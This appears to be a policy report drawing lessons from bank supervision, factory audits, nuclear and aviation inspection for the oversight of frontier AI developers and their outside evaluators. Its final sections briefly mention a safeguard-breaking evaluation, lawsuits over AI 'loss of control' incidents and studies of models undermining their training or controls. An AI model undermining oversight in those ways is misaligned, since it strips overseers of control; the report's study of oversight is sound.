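A bank that gets an unexpectedly bad rating may have problems that its accounts don't yet show, and it might have had to shrink even with a better rating. When the researchers adjusted for how strict each examiner usually was, the fall in assets was almost the same, at 5.6%. This shows that banks were not just reacting to harsh examiners. But an examiner's usual strictness is the part of a rating that has least to do with the bank itself, so removing it makes the effect of the rating harder to separate from the effect of the bank's own problems.

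### What supervision costs

Reduced lending is the most common drawback in these studies. Kiser and colleagues (2012) found that loans grew more slowly after supervisors downgraded a bank, and Bassett and colleagues (2015) found slower credit growth when supervisory standards tightened. The stricter examiners in *Supervising Failing Banks* also reduced lending during the crisis, and Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for earlier intervention.

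Hirtle and her co-authors found no such drop in lending, perhaps because they measured how much time supervisors spend on a bank rather than the effect of a downgrade. More supervision does not necessarily lead to a worse rating. A bank that gets more of its supervisors' time may have more conversations about risk and make better loans as a result, while a bank that is suddenly downgraded has to reduce its risk quickly, and the fastest way is to lend less.

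Less lending doesn't always harm society. Savings banks in the Dallas district lent freely when nobody was supervising them, and the public insurance fund covered many of the resulting losses. The Portuguese study concerned "zombie lending", which keeps failing firms alive, so a reduction is welcome. But it does do harm when a sound business can't get a loan in a recession, and Beyhaghi and colleagues warn that supervisors tend to become stricter after a crisis, when credit is most valuable.

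This makes it hard to say how much supervision would be ideal. Tarullo points out that a government could remove all risk from banking only by restricting banks to completely safe assets such as government bonds, which would leave no credit for households and businesses. Congress has never told supervisors how safe banks should be. A study can therefore show that supervision reduces risk without showing that the reduction was worth the lost lending.

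Banks also have to pay for compliance, including staff and new data systems. These costs did not visibly reduce profits at the companies that Hirtle and her co-authors studied, but those companies were fairly large. A small bank has less income over which to spread the cost of a new system. Taxpayers and banks also fund the supervisors. The three federal agencies' annual supervision budgets totaled about $3.9 billion around 2019, based on figures in Beyhaghi and colleagues. By comparison, the additional failures in the Dallas district caused an estimated loss of more than $10 billion in roughly 2019 dollars.

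Comparisons between countries are less favourable to supervision. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2004) compared bank regulation in 107 countries and warned against relying too heavily on direct government supervision. A later study by Barth and other colleagues (2013) suggests that supervision can make banks less efficient. But Delis and Staikouras (2011) found that banks generally took fewer risks in countries with more on-site examinations and sanctions.

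These results may differ because supervisors with similar legal powers can use them differently. Barth, Caprio and Levine relied largely on a survey of what the law allowed, whereas Delis and Staikouras counted examinations and penalties. Countries also differ in many other ways that affect their banks, and a government may give its supervisors more power because its banks are already in trouble. Cross-country studies therefore can't overturn the evidence from Dallas, but they are a good reason to doubt that giving supervisors more legal power is enough to make banks take fewer risks.

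### How far the Dallas result reaches

The study of the move to Dallas isolates the effect of supervision better than any of the others. The move happened for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition, the rules stayed the same, and similar lenders with different supervisors did not behave in the same way. The study provides strong evidence that the loss of supervision caused the additional risky investment, and somewhat weaker evidence for the estimates of failures and costs.

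It applies most directly to lenders like those savings banks. They had very little capital, so their owners stood to gain from a successful gamble while the insurance fund would bear most of the losses from a bad one. They had also just received permission to enter unfamiliar markets. A bank with more of its owners' money at stake might behave better without supervision. The better-capitalised savings banks in the district took as much extra risk as the others, but few of them had much capital by modern standards.

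The result also concerns the difference between ordinary supervision and almost none, so it is more relevant to a government starting from almost nothing, as most are with frontier AI, than to one deciding whether to expand a well-staffed agency. Doubling a team of forty examiners could achieve far less than replacing the two field agents in Dallas did. Hirtle and her co-authors offer the best evidence that more attention still helps when an agency is already well staffed, but their result depends on the top banks in each district having no other advantage over the banks they were matched with.

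## Why does bank supervision fail?

Supervision can make banks safer on average and still fail badly at a particular bank. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which collapsed in March 2023, examiners missed part of the danger. They recorded many serious weaknesses but did not get the bank to fix them in time. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, expects such failures to recur. He argues that examiners have no clear standard to apply and that their superiors can't easily check their work. The superiors use checklists instead, which discourage examiners from using their own judgment.

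### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Between 2019 and 2021 its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion, and it put much of the new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. The bonds were almost certain to pay out in full, but their market value fell by roughly 6% for each percentage point that interest rates rose. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so customers who began to doubt the bank had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

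Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which reduced the market value of SVB's bonds. SVB reported $15 billion of owners' capital at the end of that year, but Tarullo notes that at market prices it would have been about minus $3 billion. The rules let all but the largest banks ignore such losses until they sold the bonds, so SVB's capital still looked healthy.

The Federal Reserve (2023), the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), published a review of its own work seven weeks after the bank failed. The table summarises what Federal Reserve staff knew and did.

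| Date | What supervisors had learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | Risk management had important gaps | Kept rating management "satisfactory" |
| November 2021 | Stress tests and emergency funding plans were inadequate | Sent six findings, but postponed a downgrade |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Sent three urgent findings and gave SVB 90 days to respond |
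| July and August 2022 | SVB lacked enough readily saleable assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test | Accepted its explanation; downgraded management, but called its liquidity sufficient |
| October 2022 | SVB had changed the test's assumptions | Planned to assess the changes in 2023 |
| November 2022 | SVB's interest rate modelling was weak | Sent their first formal finding on interest rates, after noting deficiencies since 2020 |
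| December 2022 | Clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |

Until 2021 SVB was in the Federal Reserve's programme for regional banks. One person typically covered its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand), interest rate risk and investments, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review (SVBFG was SVB's parent company). Supervisors spent fewer hours on SVB between 2017 and 2019 even as it grew, and they gave its liquidity the top rating every year until 2021.

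In February 2021 SVB moved into the programme for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, which meant a larger supervisory team and, later, stricter rules. The threshold had been $50 billion until 2018, and the Federal Reserve estimates that raising it delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Nobody had planned the handover properly, and the new team was not due to take over until July. Its first examination began in August and found basic weaknesses, including that SVB's main stress test assumed a crisis would develop gradually.

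SVB responded to the findings by replacing its chief risk officer, although the post stayed empty for most of 2022, and by building a new stress test. The test showed a liquidity shortfall, which over a 30-day horizon had reached about $18 billion by the end of August. SVB began to arrange more borrowing, but in October it also changed two assumptions in the test, which reduced the amount it needed by about $13 billion without adding any cash. It had done something similar in April, when it changed a model of depositors' behaviour so that its interest rate risk looked smaller. Meanwhile it was removing its hedges, the contracts that protected it against rising rates. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also criticises the bank for ignoring early signs of trouble.

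Federal Reserve staff briefed the board in Washington on rising interest rates on 14 February 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*. On 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Officials closed the bank that day, with 31 supervisory findings still open, including all six from November 2021.

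### What supervisors missed and what they left alone

Examiners failed to see how little time SVB would have in a crisis. Tarullo observes that they looked almost exclusively at how the bank managed its liquidity rather than how much it had. They knew its bonds were safe from default but did not recognise how far rising interest rates had reduced their sale price. A model used by staff in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem, but nobody seems to have followed it up.

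The 31 open findings give some idea of what the examiners focused on. Thirteen concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates.

The failure to act had different causes. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe supervisors as too deliberative and too focused on gathering more evidence and reaching consensus. When SVB's new supervisory team considered a downgrade in autumn 2021, the officials involved decided they needed more evidence to support it, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. They downgraded SVB in August 2022, which created a presumption that they would at least draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement. They were still drafting it when the bank failed.

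Staff told the reviewers that senior officials had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this. In 2021 staff warned SVB to expect an enforcement agreement on information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog considers the conclusions about this change in attitude the most interesting in the review, but also the most vague.

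These conclusions also suited the official in charge. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reports that Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, led the review. He had taken the job only in 2022, so much of the blame for the change in attitude fell on his predecessor. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* criticises the review for blaming looser rules instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. Higher rates explain why SVB's bonds lost value, but other banks faced the same rates and most survived.

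Nobody can know whether earlier action would have saved the bank. According to the review, even better access to emergency borrowing might not have stopped the run. But in November 2021 the Federal Reserve had not yet begun to raise rates, so SVB could probably have sold many of its long-term bonds at a much smaller loss. A year later, selling them might have revealed that the bank was insolvent. The nine months spent building the case for a downgrade were therefore a serious delay.

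### Why Tarullo expects it to happen again

A single bank failure is weak evidence about supervision in general. Reviewers know that the bank failed, so decisions that were reasonable at the time can look foolish, and the public rarely hears about the banks that supervisors saved. Tarullo therefore bases his argument mainly on the conditions under which all bank supervisors work.

Because Congress has set no target for how safe banks should be, people can blame supervisors for almost any failure, and supervisors can't easily explain why a bank that follows the rules is still too risky. Tarullo proposes that supervisors protect the level of safety the existing rules were meant to achieve. At SVB, that would have meant asking whether the bank would still have enough capital if it had to sell its bonds. By the same standard, supervisors should not tell a bank how to organise its risk management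 when another arrangement works just as well.

Superiors also find it hard to tell whether examiners are doing a good job. Banks complain when examiners demand too much, but nobody complains when they overlook a danger, and the losses may not appear for years. For example, staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Federal Reserve's supervision of regional and large banks "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the ability of the team responsible for SVB. Those staff also took part in decisions about SVB's ratings, so they were partly assessing their own work.

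Agency leaders can't watch examiners at work, so they keep control by setting priorities and checking that examiners have covered them. Over time, the priorities become a checklist. Examiners who complete it have some protection if the bank later fails for a reason not on the list, but they may be reprimanded if they neglect an item to follow a hunch. If superiors reject an examiner's concern and the bank finds out, it may stop taking that examiner seriously.

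Tarullo has asked many supervisors over the years whether fear of blame for a future failure outweighs these pressures. They generally told him that any given bank's failure is unlikely and far off, while ignoring the leadership's priorities hurts their careers immediately. He admits this was not a scientific survey.

In his view, even leaders who want rigorous supervision can therefore discourage examiners from using the judgment they were hired for. The same checklist can also lead to unnecessary demands, because examiners may raise minor faults to show they have been thorough. Banks can then be right that supervision is fussy, even while it misses their most serious risks.

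Politics also weakens supervision, because in good times many people want credit and few worry about a future banking crisis. In 2006, American bank regulators proposed guidance on commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Political pressure may also limit supervisors' budgets. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

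None of this contradicts the evidence, which Tarullo accepts, that supervision reduces risk on average. Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks would fail in a decade without supervision, and 10 would fail with it. Supervision would have halved the number of failures, but inspectors general could still write damning reports on the ten banks that failed.

Tarullo cites the Federal Reserve's internal reviews of its supervision before the 2007 to 2009 crisis, which made many of the same criticisms as the reviews of 2023. If the same faults returned after more than a decade of reforms, they are probably not just the mistakes of one team. Tarullo also thinks the failures of SVB, Signature and First Republic in quick succession suggest that supervision does not reliably catch serious weaknesses. This is weaker evidence because the three failures were not independent. Signature and First Republic collapsed amid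 the panic that began at SVB, and Tarullo himself thinks First Republic might otherwise have survived.

### Capture and forbearance

Regulatory capture is a more familiar explanation for weak supervision. Examiners might go easy on a bank because they hope it will hire them. They might also come to share its managers' outlook after years of daily contact.

The evidence for the first kind of capture is weaker than is often assumed. If examiners traded leniency for jobs, we would expect banks to reward the lenient ones. But according to Tarullo, a 2014 study by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi of moves between regulators and banks concluded that banks hire supervisors for their expertise, which is more valuable when enforcement becomes tougher. Ambitious examiners would then have a reason to be rigorous. This finding does not rule out corrupt bargains in individual cases, but it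 makes them a poor explanation for weak supervision in general.

A shared outlook between supervisors and bankers is harder to measure. SVB's supervisors adopted the bank's description of its 30-day liquidity deficit as "operational", meaning that the bank had the assets but lacked the arrangements to turn them into cash quickly. They also chose not to cite the bank for having no chief risk officer, because it was looking for one. They may have come to share the outlook of SVB's managers, or they may have doubted that their superiors would support a tougher response.

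The change of SVB's supervisory team in 2021 is more suggestive evidence that supervisors become lenient as they get to know a bank's managers. Within months, the new team found basic weaknesses in a bank that its predecessors had rated satisfactory for years. However, the new team was also larger and more specialised, and it was preparing SVB for stricter standards, so it might have found the same weaknesses even if its members had known the managers well.

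Supervisors can decide not to act on a known problem, which is called forbearance, even when they have no sympathy for the bank. Edward Kane, who studied the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, argued that officials delayed closing insolvent institutions because a closure would make them look incompetent. Delaying closures until they had left office could protect their reputations and their prospects of a well-paid job, but taxpayers' losses grew in the meantime.

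Tarullo thinks this explains less today. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to investigate every bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, so a supervisor who waits may get more blame later. He also sees no sign that supervisors delayed closing banks in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. But *Supervising Failing Banks* found that stricter supervision led to earlier closures in that crisis, which is hard to reconcile with his view. Delay is sometimes sensible, because closing a bank during a panic may harm others. At SVB, though, supervisors were already slow to act long before any panic.

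Regulators have several ways to limit capture, but there is little direct evidence on how well they work.

| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating examiners | A newcomer is less attached to the managers and to past ratings | SVB's new team found more, but needed months to learn the bank and hesitated to overturn a recent rating |
| A cooling-off period before an examiner can join a supervised bank | Leniency can't lead directly to a job | May achieve little if banks mainly hire for expertise, and could make recruitment harder |
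| Examining one issue at several banks | An unusual bank stands out, and no single team controls the conclusion | SVB's first such liquidity review, in 2023, provisionally found its stress test inadequate, but the bank failed before the review was complete |
| Peer review by other supervisors | Colleagues can challenge a lenient judgment | Can also delay a strict judgment, as the search for consensus did at SVB |

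The Federal Reserve combines some of these ideas in its supervision of the eight largest American banks. Committees bring the teams for each bank together with economists and market specialists, and supervisors can raise a concern informally before committing to it. Tarullo considers the arrangement promising but hard to evaluate. Some participants told him it had become rigid even before the recent cuts, and he doubts that agencies could afford to extend it to thousands of smaller banks.

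### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The American agencies have since reduced supervision. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was also cutting jobs. That month the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a narrower definition of an unsafe banking practice, focused on material harm to a bank's finances. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for any examination of one issue across several banks.

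The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings in November 2025 so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. SVB would probably have qualified in August 2022, when supervisors found serious faults in its governance but considered its capital and liquidity acceptable.

Defenders of these changes say that examiners spend too much time on paperwork. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants them to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to processes and documentation. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, made a similar case in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He compared examination to management consulting and argued that supervisors already had considerable powers and should direct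 them at core financial risks such as those that brought down SVB.

The supervision of SVB partly supports this argument, since examiners made a long list of findings on information technology and supervisors were preoccupied with how the bank managed liquidity. Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes overreach, but he calls the new policy badly misguided. A bank's processes can reveal a danger before its finances do. At SVB, examiners recorded serious faults in risk management while the bank's profits and capital still looked strong. The defenders' argument is also a better reason to move examiners from technology to liquidity than to employ fewer of them.

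It may take years to learn what the cuts have done. Tarullo points out that officials can relax supervision without changing any published rules, a practice he calls "stealth deregulation". Outsiders don't know, for example, whether the "processes" that now get less attention include checks on the models banks use to estimate their losses, and a weak model may do no visible harm until markets fall.

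### What effective supervision needs

Supervisors need to be able to escalate a concern before they can prove it will lead to losses. After the 2023 failures, the Government Accountability Office recommended a clearer process for doing this. Tarullo describes one version, in which the agency names the officials who will decide and gives them a deadline. If SVB's supervisory team had proposed its downgrade in November 2021 under a 60-day limit, the team's superiors would have had to approve or reject it by January 2022. Some early warnings will be wrong, so the first response should be easy to reverse.

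This is one reason to have graduated penalties. Supervisors might first require extra reporting from a bank, then limit its growth, and later fine it or remove its managers. They also shouldn't have to argue for each step anew. After the savings bank crisis, Congress required regulators to take increasingly strict measures as a bank's capital fell below set levels. But SVB's reported capital stayed high, so these rules didn't require its supervisors to act. A failed liquidity test, or an urgent finding left open for a year, would have been a better trigger.

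Supervisors also need independence from politicians and from the banks. American bank regulators fund themselves, so Congress can't easily punish them through their budgets. Their protection from the president weakened in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that he could dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to extend to some bank regulators, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. But independence is not enough. The Federal Reserve was independent when its own leaders made staff more reluctant to act against SVB.

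Finally, examiners need a standard that specifies the result a bank must achieve. A bank might have to show that it could pay its customers if they withdrew half its uninsured deposits within two days. Examiners could check this by making the bank carry out trial asset sales and borrowing, so the bank could not pass by writing a better policy. Officials would still have to revise the standard as conditions changed, since no large American bank before SVB had lost deposits so quickly.

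## Who should do the inspecting?

A government can inspect AI developers with its own staff, or leave the work to private auditors or the developers' own employees. The best evidence, from an experiment with factories in India, suggests that private auditors report much more honestly when the company doesn't choose or pay them and someone repeats a sample of their work. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have invited in do not yet work under those conditions.

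### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state certified the auditors and did not let them work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, but an auditor who reported a violation could still lose the client.

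Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system that ran for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

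Independent teams also took measurements at those remaining factories and found that 59% exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), whereas the auditors had reported 7%. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited responded by polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

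Some auditors worked in both systems and reported more honestly in the new one, so incompetence doesn't explain the false readings. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Repeat measurements may also be harder to arrange for some parts of an AI audit. A second team can rerun a test of a model's safeguards, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer's executives listen to their safety staff.

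### Sending the government's own inspectors

California's workplace safety agency picks some workplaces in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) paired 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. It found no sign that inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often.

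The study measured injuries using insurance claims, so the result doesn't depend on the inspectors' own records. An employer might discourage workers from filing claims after an inspection, but that would mostly hide minor injuries, and the large fall in costs suggests that serious injuries became rarer too. The study doesn't show whether government staff are better than private auditors, because it had no comparison group inspected by private auditors. It does show that a brief visit from an official with the power to impose fines can reduce harm.

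Extra government inspections achieved much less in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) studied 960 factories, including many from the audit experiment. For two years, the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group, but had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing which factories to visit. Compliance in that group improved only slightly.

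The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they went to half of the factories less than once a year, but those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers estimate that the visits inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the direct comparison between the two groups.

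Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each random inspection by the federal workplace safety agency prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and they estimate that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. There are few enough frontier AI developers that officials could inspect all of them, but they would still have to choose which models, teams and decisions to examine. These results are a reason to let them follow good leads rather than a fixed list.

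### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, companies listed on a stock exchange choose and pay their financial auditors, but a public body checks the auditors' work. Congress created that body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

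*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors with clients listed in the United States. Some of the auditors' governments allowed the board to inspect them, and others refused. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. These differences did not exist before the inspections began. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that inspecting auditors improves audits even if the client still pays the auditor.

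Someone also has to oversee the board. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and had gone back over those audits. One person who leaked information had left the board for a job at KPMG, and another was hoping to get a job there. KPMG's interest in the board's former staff is consistent with the finding that banks hire supervisors for their expertise, but in this case the firm also got confidential information.

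### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They walk around the plant, read its logs and talk to operators every day. The commission moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too attached to the people they oversee.

Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were there every day but missed a serious danger because they lacked the right expertise. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the commission's staff had seen some of the warning signs but had not understood their significance.

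Staff elsewhere in the commission had been worried about this type of reactor. In autumn 2001 they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by the end of December, but the commission let it run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general concluded that the cost to the plant's owner had strongly influenced the decision. One near-disaster doesn't show that resident inspectors do little good, and we can't compare similar plants with and without them because every American nuclear plant has them.

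### When the company's staff act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in the unit that did this, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. The employees were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked whether a design met the agency's rules, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

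Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A congressional investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey of such employees, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure.

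The investigation also describes FAA managers who overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so replacing the company's employees with officials would not have solved everything. Delegation also has practical advantages. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Flying had become very safe during decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, but delegation is more dangerous when the agency has too few experts to notice what the company's staff leave out.

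AI developers decide whether most models are ready for release, usually without any official reviewing the decision. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that internal auditors examine a company's risk management and report to the board of directors instead of senior managers. They could correct directors' false impressions of the risk and give whistleblowers someone to approach. But Schuett warns that senior managers may capture the internal auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. He considers outside auditors and supervisors more independent.

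The table applies the evidence to the four kinds of inspector a government could use for AI.

| Inspector | Independence | Expertise and access | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Good, unless politicians or the industry lean on them | Can have legal powers of access; specialists are hard to recruit | Workplaces in California; nuclear plants |
| Private auditors whom the company pays | Weak, since the company can replace them | Often skilled, but see what the company lets them see | Gujarat's original system |
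| Private auditors whom the state assigns and checks | Better, if the checks are real | Can combine private skill with legal powers | Gujarat's new system |
| Company staff acting for the state | Poor, since the company controls their careers | Know the product best and are always there | Boeing |

### The dispute over AI auditors

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, do most of the auditing, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for the expertise, staff and agility it requires. The state would play a role similar to its role in accounting. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

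Several of the paper's listed authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which test AI models and could gain work from such a system. According to the paper, being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim in it.

Government has too few specialists partly because of limited funding. CAISSI has very little money, whereas the better-funded UK AISI kept breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards. Private evaluators are short of people too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that only three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

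A company that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Accreditation only limits the problem. If ten auditors meet the official standard and two of them are known to be easy on clients, a developer will be tempted to hire one of the two, and the other eight will notice that leniency attracts clients. Gujarat's auditors were certified when they reported those false readings. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around. They also consider it urgent to explore alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

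A private evaluator without legal powers also depends on the developer for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers volunteered access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the balance of power favors developers over evaluators.

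This can affect what they write, even if nobody pays them. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first planned to give the researchers two days on site, but they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. An official who can demand the transcripts has less reason to worry about deterring developers.

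ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which an invited evaluator can't do. But a state can also compel access on behalf of private experts. The EU can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and Illinois will require private audits from 2028. Schuett and colleagues want both regulators and third parties to oversee developers closely while governments build their own expertise.

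A government could adapt Gujarat's new system to AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, an agency would assign each one an evaluator at random, and government testers would repeat a sample of the tests. This would largely answer the objection about lenient auditors while still using private specialists. But most qualified evaluators have ties to the developers, so a random draw would often pick someone with a conflict of interest. The agency might have to choose from a short list at first, or pay to train new evaluators.

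### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also included time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a company might also welcome it for other findings.

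Reuters, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. They feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text.

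Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. In October Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If it treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it will keep the right to approve reports by an evaluator it chose and is paying. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

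OpenAI's arrangements are further along and differ between assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access.

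Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company should see what the public can't. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

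Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer investigation, in which a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Under the publication terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence but can't have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

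METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire looks more like a contractor. It will help monitor and debug training runs and share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

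NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make employees hesitate to raise safety concerns with assessors.

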